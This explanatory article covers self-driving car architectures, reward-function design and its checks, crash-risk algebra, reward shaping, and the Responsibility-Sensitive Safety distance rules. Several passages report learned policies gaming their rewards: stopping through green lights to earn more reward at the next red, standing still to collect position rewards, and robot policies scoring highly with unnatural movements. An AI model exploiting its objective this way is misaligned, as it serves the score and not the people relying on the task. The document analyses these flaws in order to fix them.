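# Self-driving cars: specifying safe driving, testing it in simulation, and explaining the learned policy

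## Objectives, driving policies and explanations

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can steer, brake and accelerate on its own. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none to full. At level 2, the software handles steering and speed while a person behind the wheel watches the road and stays responsible. At level 4, the system drives alone in the areas and conditions its developer has approved, and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

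Developers of self-driving cars have to decide what counts as good driving, specify it in a form a computer can score, and check whether the car drives that way. They do much of the checking in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. Showing with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road. A software change can require new evidence, and road tests expose other people to the failures the testers are looking for.

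### Pipelines and end-to-end models

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older of the two main designs, a pipeline of separate modules. Perception uses sensor data to detect and classify objects, mark out the drivable area, and estimate the positions and speeds of surrounding road users. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning produces a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Most such systems also have a localization module, which estimates the car's own position, often using a detailed map.

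The modules pass each other structured data, such as a box around each vehicle and a forecast path for it. An engineer investigating a bad stop can therefore inspect this data to find which module failed. For example, the perception module may have missed a pedestrian, or it may have detected her but the prediction module forecast the wrong path. The engineer can then replace only the faulty module.

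The drawback is that engineers tune each module against its own measure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that perception measures may have little to do with planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. For example, a detection score might count a missed parked car in a side street as heavily as a missed cyclist straight ahead.

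An end-to-end model is a single neural network trained to map sensor input to a planned path or to the controls. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training measures the error in the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to it (the gradient), and shifts the weights to shrink the error. In an end-to-end model, training adjusts every weight to reduce error in the final driving, including the weights that process the camera image. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs."

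The term "end-to-end" covers a variety of methods, though. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites one that takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command and outputs an action, with no perception or prediction step in between. Other methods train the network to drive and also to detect objects, estimate depth or forecast which space will be occupied. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls the term "overloaded" and proposes a looser test, under which a system is end-to-end if developers organise its internal structure and its training around the final plan. By this test, an end-to-end model can keep most of the old modules, as long as developers train them together.

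### Imitation, reinforcement and self-play

In either design, a policy turns observations into actions. Programmers can write the policy by hand, but in current systems it is usually largely or entirely a neural network, which developers can train in a few ways.

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of people driving. The recordings pair what the sensors registered at each moment with what the driver did next, and training adjusts the network's weights until its output comes close to the driver's action. Its attraction is that nobody has to write a formula for good driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy, who said that Tesla had found "codifying human values" very difficult in its older modular code. He argues that a network trained on human driving also acquires human values, for instance about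 when to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Imitation alone does not guarantee this, because training pulls the network towards whatever the recorded drivers did, including their bad habits, and a close match on recorded situations does not show how it will behave in others. Small errors can also compound. A policy that drifts towards the kerb soon meets views that careful drivers seldom recorded, and its next output is likely to be worse.

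In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a reward function gives each step a number, and training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of those numbers. This requires no record of the right action. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes many of the algorithms as alternating between estimating from experience how well the current policy scores and using that estimate to choose a new one. An untrained policy drives very badly, so it is natural to train it in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a loop, in which the company's driving model gathers simulated experience and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Developers can also train a policy by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning.

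Self-play trains a driving policy by having copies of it control many or all of the vehicles on a simulated road. Four copies might approach a junction from four sides, each with its own destination and its own reward. The experience of all four is used to improve the policy they share, so every car drives a little better in the next round. Researchers used the same idea to train programs for board games such as Go. In driving, self-play produces a great deal of experience among cars that react, without any human recordings. However, the copies can settle on habits that work only among themselves, such as a way of merging that no human driver would expect. A policy trained this way therefore still has to encounter traffic that behaves as people do.

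### What companies run in 2026

Companies' own documents show that both designs are in use and are often mixed. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes something close to the pipeline. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (Zoox, 2026) lists five integrated functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. A separate collision-avoidance system, with its own perception and algorithms, checks whether the planned path is safe. It can reject the main system's plan (The Next Web, 2026).

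Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, places its system between these designs. Its components pass each other learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning no engineer assigned, and gradients run through the whole model during training. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which software can check. One component fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained on images and text together, handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce its behaviour. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

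Tesla represents the end-to-end extreme. Its announcement of version 15 of Full Self-Driving, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), refers to an "end-to-end driving network", although navigation is so far learned end-to-end only for the start and end of a trip. The version that car owners use is a driver-assistance product. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) states in a footnote that this version requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The same document reports that Tesla launched unsupervised robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, while its San Francisco Bay Area service still used safety drivers.

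NVIDIA uses an end-to-end stack for the main driving task and runs a classical stack in parallel as a guardrail. The first car to use this system is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it provides level 2 assistance. NVIDIA expected this assistance to reach American roads by the end of 2026. The British company Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, according to Understanding AI.

### Reward, return and objective

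Reinforcement learning also supplies exact terms for what "good driving" amounts to once someone has written it down, and they serve for testing as well as for training. Knox and colleagues define a policy π as a mapping from each state, meaning the situation at one moment, to a probability distribution over actions. (A real car has only its sensors' reading of the state.) One drive is a trajectory τ, a list that alternates states and actions: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to a last state at time T. The reward function R takes a state, the action and the state that follows, and gives a number. The sum of those numbers is the return of the drive:

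G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t from 1 to T − 1

The objective J is the expected return:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

where the expectation runs over drives that begin in a state from some distribution D and then follow the policy π. If J is higher for policy A than for policy B, then A is the better policy according to J, and a different J may rank them the other way round. Control engineers often work with a cost to minimise in place of a return to maximise, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.

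A developer cannot observe J directly, but can estimate it by averaging G over many drives. This estimate is unbiased as long as the starting states are drawn from D.

The mix of drives can change which policy has the higher expected return J, even when the reward function stays the same. Consider an invented example with two policies and one reward. On an ordinary drive, the brisk policy earns a return of 10 and the cautious policy 8, because the brisk one arrives sooner. On a drive where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the brisk policy averages −30 and the cautious one 6. If such a pedestrian appears on 1 drive in 100, J is 9.6 for the brisk policy and 7.98 for the cautious one. At 1 drive in 10, the figures are 6 and 7.8. The two policies tie at 1 drive in 19, and above that rate the cautious one scores higher. A published reward function therefore doesn't fully specify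 the objective unless the developer also publishes the mix of drives.

D specifies only how drives begin. The rest of a drive also depends on how other road users behave, which the developer chooses in a simulator. Making the simulated pedestrians bolder, for example, would also change J.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, engineers feed the policy a recording and compare its output at each moment with what the recorded driver did. The recording continues unchanged whatever the policy outputs. Such a test takes few resources and is easy to repeat. However, if the policy steers slightly too far left at every step, the test registers a series of tiny errors, because each new frame puts the car back where the human driver had it.

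In a closed-loop test, the error can accumulate. The simulator moves the car according to the policy's action, computes what the sensors would now register, and feeds that to the policy, so the same slight bias can eventually put the car in the next lane. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the two kinds of test can give different results about which inputs cause failures.

Each simulated drive plays out a scenario, which consists of a road layout, the conditions, and the other road users and what they do over a short time. Test engineers write scenarios by hand, generate them by varying quantities such as speed and distance, or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports. The models that control the other road users are called traffic agents. The simplest kind replays a recorded path. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but is "completely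 indifferent to your actions". If the car under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, a replayed car behind may hit it, and the test records a crash that a real driver would have avoided. Waymo calls such replay open-loop simulation, which is a slightly confusing term because the tested car's actions do change what it observes next, even though the other road users don't react to them.

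### What made the car stop?

Suppose a car stops at a red light. One can ask whether its objective penalises crossing on red heavily enough relative to the value of time saved, and whether it allows the car to cross when a police officer waves traffic through. The answers depend on what people want from a driver, so no record of the car's behaviour can settle them. Such questions matter in practice, since Knox and colleagues found flaws in most of the published driving rewards they examined.

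Engineers can measure whether the policy meets the objective by running thousands of approaches to red lights, in rain, in low sun or behind a lorry that hides the signal, and counting the failures.

Why this car stopped on this occasion is a separate question. It may have responded to the red light or to the brake lights of the car in front. A policy that relied on the brake lights could still perform well in any test where the two signals nearly always occur together.

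People commonly answer that last question by giving a purpose, such as that the car stopped to avoid a collision. This is useful because anyone who knows what a policy is for, and that it performs well, can predict much of its behaviour without examining the network. But the purpose belongs first to the engineers who wrote the penalty, and the penalty explains why training produced a policy that stops at red lights. Neither fact describes what the computer did in the second before the brakes engaged. An explanation by process does, by tracing the steps from the camera image to the brake command.

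How much the two explanations differ depends on the design. Some pipeline planners use a cost function to compare candidate paths while the car is moving, so the objective is part of the process. A log can then show that the planner rejected the path through the junction because of its red-light penalty. Reinforcement learning instead uses the reward to train a policy network beforehand, and the car need not compute the reward while driving.

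This is one reason Waymo, which is arguing for its own architecture, complains that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions. Tesla has built tools to make its network interpretable, according to Teslarati, but the two tools in that report reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and simulate the road. They can help engineers check how the network represents the street and test how it drives, but they don't yet show why it braked. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the action, even if other explanations sound plausible. If the explanation is that the car stopped for a red light, engineers can begin to test it by turning the light green in the simulator, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the car still stops.

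## Writing safe driving as a reward function

In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines safe driving, so its designer has to decide how much reward to assign to each part of a drive.

### Many outcomes, many people

Knox and colleagues name eight things that a driving reward may need to measure: progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on people and things outside the car. Several of these are hard to measure even on their own. If the reward for progress is the share of the route that the car covers, a robotaxi that always stops halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though hardly anyone wants to get out halfway. Breaking the law can bring fines, lost time or prison, which have no common unit. Counting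 collisions misses the fear that passengers can feel when a driver brakes late, even if the car was never in danger.

The designer then has to combine the measurements. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the usual method is a weighted sum. The weights determine, for instance, how many minutes of delay are as bad as one hard jolt. People will disagree about them because a passenger in a hurry, a cyclist in the next lane, the taxi company and the regulator have different interests, and driving customs vary by region. Engineers can avoid some weights by ranking rules by priority, so that no saving in time makes up for a collision, but then they have to agree on the ranking.

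Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure, called the value of a statistical life, was $11.6 million in 2020. It would be harder to put a price on a passenger's fear.

There is also no agreed way to tell whether one reward function is better than another. Knox and colleagues found no research that measured how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects. In their experience, designers train a policy, watch it drive, and consider which part of the formula might have caused the behaviour they dislike. This makes it hard to tell whether the problem is a bad reward or poor learning. Official statistics don't solve this problem either. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the distance driven between times when the automation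 switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions but makes that figure worse.

### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can run without a complete definition of good driving. Failing any of checks 1 to 4 means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning sign.

1. Look for shaping, meaning terms that reward a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and not an outcome, such as arriving. If there are any, make sure they can't change which policy is best.
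2. Take two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way, and see whether the better drive has the higher return.
3. Work out how much crash risk the reward tolerates, and compare it with the risk people accept.
4. Watch trained policies for bad habits, and see whether the reward pays for them.
5. Look for missing outcomes. A reward that pays for progress and ignores passengers gives the policy no reason to brake gently.
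6. Look for outcomes that count twice. A penalty for collisions and another for repair bills both charge for the same dented door.
7. Ask how the designers arrived at the formula. If they kept adjusting it until the policy drove well, it may suit only their algorithm and their test roads.
8. See whether the published description is complete, including the conditions that end a drive, the length of a time step and the discount factor.

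The discount factor, γ, can change an objective a great deal. Most learning algorithms multiply a reward by γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. CIRL, a 2018 method for training policies in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, used γ = 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second. A crash five seconds ahead is 50 steps away, and 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005, so a penalty of 100 counts as about half a point. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list discounting as a separate cause of misaligned rewards. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only the CIRL paper thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the time step and the ending conditions. Knox and colleagues obtained details missing from the other nine by corresponding with their authors.

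Those ten papers come from a survey of 19, which includes every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that the team found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Thirteen of the 19 used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. For example, they penalised changing lanes, or rewarded overtaking or steering straight. These behaviours often accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers the team studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

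Any term in a reward function can conflict with another. A penalty for using fuel, for example, also discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that people want to save fuel, so trading it against safety leads to better driving overall if the weights are right. Nobody wants a car to stay centred in its lane for its own sake, so a policy that gives up safety to stay centred is worse.

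For check 2, the team compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along the route with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth paper's task, collisions appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. CIRL's reward, for example, adds the car's speed in km/h at every step, so at 60 km/h the car gains 60 points each tenth of a second. The 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian therefore cancels less than two tenths of a second of driving. The team estimated that on a 1 km route, the return is 16,900 for the crash and 0 for the parked car.

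One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game and should not be judged by road standards. Excluding it leaves six out of eight. The estimates also rest on assumptions, such as a route length of 1 km when a paper gave none, but for rewards like CIRL's, the gap is too large for a different route length to close.

The survey found no spectacular loopholes of the kind check 4 looks for, perhaps because designers had already removed them through tuning. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, later found one in the reward function of Roach, a popular planner for CARLA. It rewards the car at every step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing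 this, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

### How many kilometres per crash?

Check 3 gives a number in kilometres, and the simplest case needs only a little algebra. Suppose a reward pays r points per km, charges C points for a crash, and gives a parked car 0. A completed trip of L km returns rL. A trip that ends in a crash halfway returns rL/2 − C. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest crash halfway, driving and parking have the same expected return when

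p·rL + (1 − p)(rL/2 − C) = 0

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = C/(rL) − 1/2

The left side is the number of completed trips for each crash. The car also drives half a trip on the way to the crash, so the distance per crash is

L × (C/(rL) − 1/2 + 1/2) = C/r

The trip length cancels out. With r = 1 and C = 10, the indifference point is 10 km per crash: a policy that crashes less often than this scores above a parked car, and one that crashes more often scores below it. On 4 km trips, for instance, a success returns 4 and a crash returns 2 − 10 = −8, so two successes balance one crash, and the car has driven 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 km. (On trips longer than 20 km, a crash halfway has already earned more than its penalty, and the reward fails check 2 as well.)

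The designer needs C = 1,000,000 to put the indifference point at one crash per million km. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per about 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, which is harder to drive in. The formula also works in dollars. If a kilometre of travel were worth a net $1 (an invented figure) and a death cost $11.6 million, driving would break even with parking at one death per 11.6 million km.

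Only two of the nine published rewards score a crash lower than staying parked, and Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points for both. Both rewards penalize time, so a parked car does not score 0, and the team solved the general equation using the returns for parking, crashing and completing the trip. In LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, sitting still until time runs out returns −120 and a completed trip of 40 metres returns −31.42. A crash at average speed returns about −2,342 by the paper's formula. The survey's appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, which fits neither the formula nor the survey's final result. Driving then has the same expected return as parking when 96.17% of trips succeed, or at 1.02 km per crash. For the other reward, which is for crossing junctions, the indifference point is 0.11 km per crash.

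The team compared these distances with a rough estimate for drunk teenagers. They took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at or above a blood alcohol level of 0.08. Under all nine rewards, a policy could crash more often than the drunk teenagers and still score higher than a parked car. Under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenagers would score as well as a parked car.

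An indifference point does not predict how often a trained policy will crash. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. A policy can become that good under a lenient reward because a moving car that avoids a crash can usually finish its trip and collect the remaining reward.

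The size of C matters most when driving more safely means giving up some other reward. Suppose r = 1 and C = 10 again, and slowing down past a row of parked cars loses 0.02 points in time but removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash. A crash would lose 10 points plus, say, 5 points for the rest of the trip, so slowing down saves 0.015 points on average. Because that is less than 0.02, the policy with the highest return doesn't slow down. With C = 1,000,000 it does, because slowing down saves about 1,000 points on average.

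### Large penalties and cars that won't move

One objection to a penalty of a million is that the car will learn to stay parked. An untrained policy might crash every 100 metres. With r = 1, driving would then score higher than parking only if the penalty C were below 0.1. Under the full penalty, the policy loses about ten million points per km, and the quickest way to improve its score is to stop moving. It then gets no more driving experience, so it never learns that careful driving would score higher than parking.

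*DriveMind* (2025) reports a severe and a milder form of this problem among the older methods it tested. Policies that were penalised for collisions but not rewarded for progress ended up at almost zero speed. A parked car gets the best possible score under such a reward, so this isn't a failure of learning. Another reward emphasised smoothness, but large safety penalties dominated it, so the driving was often comfortable but overly cautious.

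Knox and colleagues acknowledge this trap and suggest two ways around it. Developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, such as one trained by imitation. Or they can set the final penalty at the level people want, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the policy improves. By the C/r formula, a policy that drives 10 km per crash still scores better than parking with a penalty of nearly 10, and one that drives 1,000 km per crash does so with a penalty of nearly 1,000. The smaller penalty is temporary, so the finished policy still has to meet the original objective. If the policy never becomes good enough for the full penalty, it will park, which is the right result if that penalty reflects the safety standard people want. Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule, and they list learning under a strict reward as a problem for later work.

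### Shaping that leaves the ranking alone

Designers add small rewards during a drive, called shaping rewards, because the most important information often comes at the end. A policy that crashes after ten minutes gets one large penalty and little indication of which of several thousand actions caused the crash. Shaping rewards make learning easier, and there is a way to add them without changing which policy is best. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999).

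The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives a number to each state. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus on top of the true reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the simplest case, where γ is 1, the bonuses for a whole drive add up to the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the designer sets Φ to 0 in every state that ends a drive, the total is −Φ(s₁), which depends only on the starting state. From a given starting state, every policy receives the same total bonus, so the bonuses don't change how the policies rank.

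For example, let Φ be minus the number of kilometres left to the destination, and start the car 5 km away. The car gains a point for each kilometre it gets closer and loses a point for each kilometre it moves away, so driving in circles adds nothing. Arriving brings the total bonus to 5. If the car crashes with 3 km to go, it has collected 2 points, and the potential then jumps from −3 to 0, which adds 3 more and brings the total to the same 5. A car that stays parked until time runs out also gets 5. Only the true reward, including its crash penalty, separates the three drives. If the designer leaves out the final jump to 0, the bonus becomes an ordinary progress reward and affects the ranking.

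A lane-centring reward can take the same form. Under an ordinary penalty for distance from the centre, a car that moves half a metre over to pass a cyclist is penalised at every step until it returns. If Φ is minus the distance from the centre in metres, the car loses half a point when it moves over and regains it when it returns.

This kind of shaping is "safe" only in that it doesn't change which policy is best. It can't correct a true reward that penalizes crashes too lightly, and a badly chosen potential may not speed up learning.

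### Trial and error, by hand and by machine

Most designers arrive at their reward function by trial and error. Eight of the authors Knox and colleagues contacted described their process, and all eight had tuned the weights or changed the terms until the policy drove well enough. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

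Tuning the reward is reasonable when the designer learns something new about good driving from it, or when it changes only separate shaping terms. Otherwise the reward can end up fitted to one algorithm and one set of test roads. Booth and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting in a small grid world where an agent must stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They ranked thousands of reward functions by how well fed the trained agent stayed. When they changed the learning algorithm or its settings, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

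They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in the same world. Of these, 68% wrote a reward that was overfitted to their algorithm or its settings, and 53% wrote one whose best policy did not do the task. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up the scores over time. If being hungry but not thirsty scores as high as having eaten, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. Driving has far more situations to score than this grid world.

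Language models can now adjust the reward function. A model writes several versions as computer code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots, not cars. Two of the authors rated the resulting behaviour. On tasks for humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two raters is a small panel, but simple scripts that the researchers wrote to make a robot hop backwards or rock in place also earned comparable scores on the walking and crawling tasks. The flaw is therefore in the benchmark's reward, and better learning would not remove it.

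*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) applies a similar loop to driving and judges each reward by how often the trained policy completes its task. This automates the search for a reward formula that trains the policy well, but someone still has to define success. If that definition ignores close passes and frightened passengers, nothing in the loop corrects for them.

### Learning the reward from people

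Instead of writing a formula, developers can fit one to human behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded driving and looks for a reward under which the drivers' choices score well. Another approach shows people pairs of drives and asks which is better. A common model of their answers, named after Bradley and Terry, ties the choice to the difference in return:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

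If drive A's total reward is 2 points higher than drive B's, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function until the predictions match people's choices. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes learned reward models as a way to cover qualities that are hard to write as fixed rules.

Knox and colleagues see two difficulties with learning a reward function. Traditional methods learn only how to weight the attributes, so a designer still has to list them. A neural network doesn't need the list, but nobody can confirm that the reward it learns is right without already knowing the right one. They suggest running the same checks on learned rewards as on hand-written ones.

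Check 3 is likely to be the hardest for a reward learned from comparisons. For a 10 km trip with r = 1, a crash penalty of 100 and one of 1,000,000 both rank a completed trip above a parked car and a parked car above a crash, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts nearly unanimous answers under either. People's choices between such drives therefore can't be used to distinguish the two penalties, although driving breaks even at one crash per 100 km under the first and one per million km under the second. To separate them, people would have to compare gambles, such as a cancelled trip against a trip with a 1-in-50,000 chance of a crash, but a video clip can't show that chance.

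IRL-VLA, one of the systems in the post-training survey, trains its reward model on labels from a benchmark's scoring formula rather than from people, so the labels don't reflect anything the formula leaves out.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes a more cautious approach. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in the kinds of situation the designer had in mind. If someone tuned a driving reward on dry roads, it may be a poor guide to driving on ice. The planner therefore considers several true objectives that could explain the written reward and avoids actions that might be bad under some of them. The results of Booth and colleagues support treating the reward as imperfect evidence, since so many experts wrote rewards that did not match the task they intended.

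### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

The 19 papers in the survey date from 2020 or earlier, but many of the same reward terms are still in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists common rewards for keeping the car aligned with the lane and steering smoothly. It also describes a small bonus for each time step without a collision, which the car would receive even if it stayed parked.

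*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds together rewards for progress along the lane and for speed, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty for finishing, crashing or leaving the road. The lane-centre penalty is ordinary shaping, like that in the 2018 racing-game paper, so the reward fails check 1. It also triggers the warning in check 6, because speed added up over equal time steps is distance, so the speed and progress terms largely reward the same thing.

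Jaeger and colleagues tried to remove shaping. Their reward is the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step, reduced while the car breaks a softer rule such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the drive, and a collision or a red-light violation also subtracts 1 point. The car can get all 100 points for the route only by finishing without an infraction.

Their results weaken the case that a driving policy needs a shaped reward to learn. Training updates a policy from batches of experience, and larger batches let developers spread the work across more computers. The driving score is a benchmark measure that combines route completion and infractions. With Roach's shaped reward, quadrupling the batch size cut the score from 34 to 2. On many routes the car had learned to stand still and collect its rewards for position and heading. With the simpler reward, the same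 change raised the score from 21 to 38, and a much longer training run reached 64.

The simpler reward still fails check 2, because a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that it does not deter an untrained policy from setting off. The main deterrent to crashing is the lost reward for the rest of the route, which shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination. Compared with finishing cleanly, a crash loses 51 points at the halfway point and 2 points with 1% of the route left.

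*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) trains cars by self-play in a simulator modelled on Gigaflow's. The cars gain reward for reaching waypoints and goals, and lose it for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and other infractions. A car that collides must stay where it is for the rest of the episode, so it also loses the chance to gain more reward. The simulator redraws most of the reward's weights at the start of each episode, and the policy receives its current weights as an input. If the new weights change the loss from a crash relative to the reward for progress, they also change how much crash risk is acceptable under the reward, so check 3 may have no single answer for such a reward.

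## Writing safe driving as rules or as a model human driver

If a weighted sum is used to score driving, a high enough score on something else can offset a dangerous act. Developers can avoid this by writing requirements that a drive either meets or breaks, and ranking them to determine which the car should break first if it can't meet them all. They can also model a good human driver and require the car to do at least as well.

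### A minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for how much room a car must leave around it and how it must react when it has too little. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car can't avoid every crash, because in the middle lane of a busy motorway it may have others on every side and be unable to stop them from hitting it. The goal of RSS is therefore a car that never causes a crash, given some assumptions about what other drivers might reasonably do.

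They formalise five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first has the simplest formula. The minimum safe distance behind a car going the same way is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative, where

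- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time,
- b is the least it must brake afterwards,
- B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

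Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m while it responds, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. If b is 6 instead of 4, the rear car brakes to a stop in 38.5 m and the safe distance falls to about 24 m.

The developer has nearly halved the "safe" distance by committing the car to brake harder in an emergency. That is reasonable on a dry road with good tyres, but the same car may not manage 6 m/s² on a wet one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, and expect them to differ for robots, human drivers, rain and ice.

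Choosing B involves a similar compromise. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m, and a car that followed at the minimum distance and used its full allowance has 5 m too little room to stop. Setting B very high prevents this, but at the limit the formula treats every car ahead as stationary. The safe distance in the example would then be 68 m, which would be hard to keep in city traffic.

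### What the proof covers

When the gap drops below d, the rear car may accelerate for ρ seconds at a rate of at most a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must not start moving.

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes is by induction. A car may set off only when its gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, there was a last moment when it was still large enough for the worst case, so a car that responds as required either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead. Either way, the car is in a safe state again, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a similar rule for sideways movement and prove that no cars collide on a multi-lane road if every car follows both rules.

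A computer can check the rules quickly because it compares the car with one other road user at a time. Each comparison may limit the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. For this to work, the definitions have to be chosen so that the requirements don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time.

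The same method applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. Someone standing in a residential street who can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², with a response time of half a second, could move 50 cm before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside that radius. If a pedestrian on the pavement has a red light, the car may assume she will stay there. It must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop, but it is not responsible for hitting her if she steps out too late for it to stop.

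The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B, that the rear car can always brake at b, that hardware and software work without error, and that the car correctly locates all other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing mistakes separately with a probabilistic argument, so the proof covers only planning.

Later work has made parts of RSS more exact. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original RSS uses equations of motion but does not write its rules in a formal logic, which makes it hard to work out what the rules imply together. The paper restates RSS in deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that the front-to-back rules prevent collisions. It also turns the verified model into Python code so that engineers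 can test in simulation whether cars move as the model assumes.

### A traffic rule as a formula

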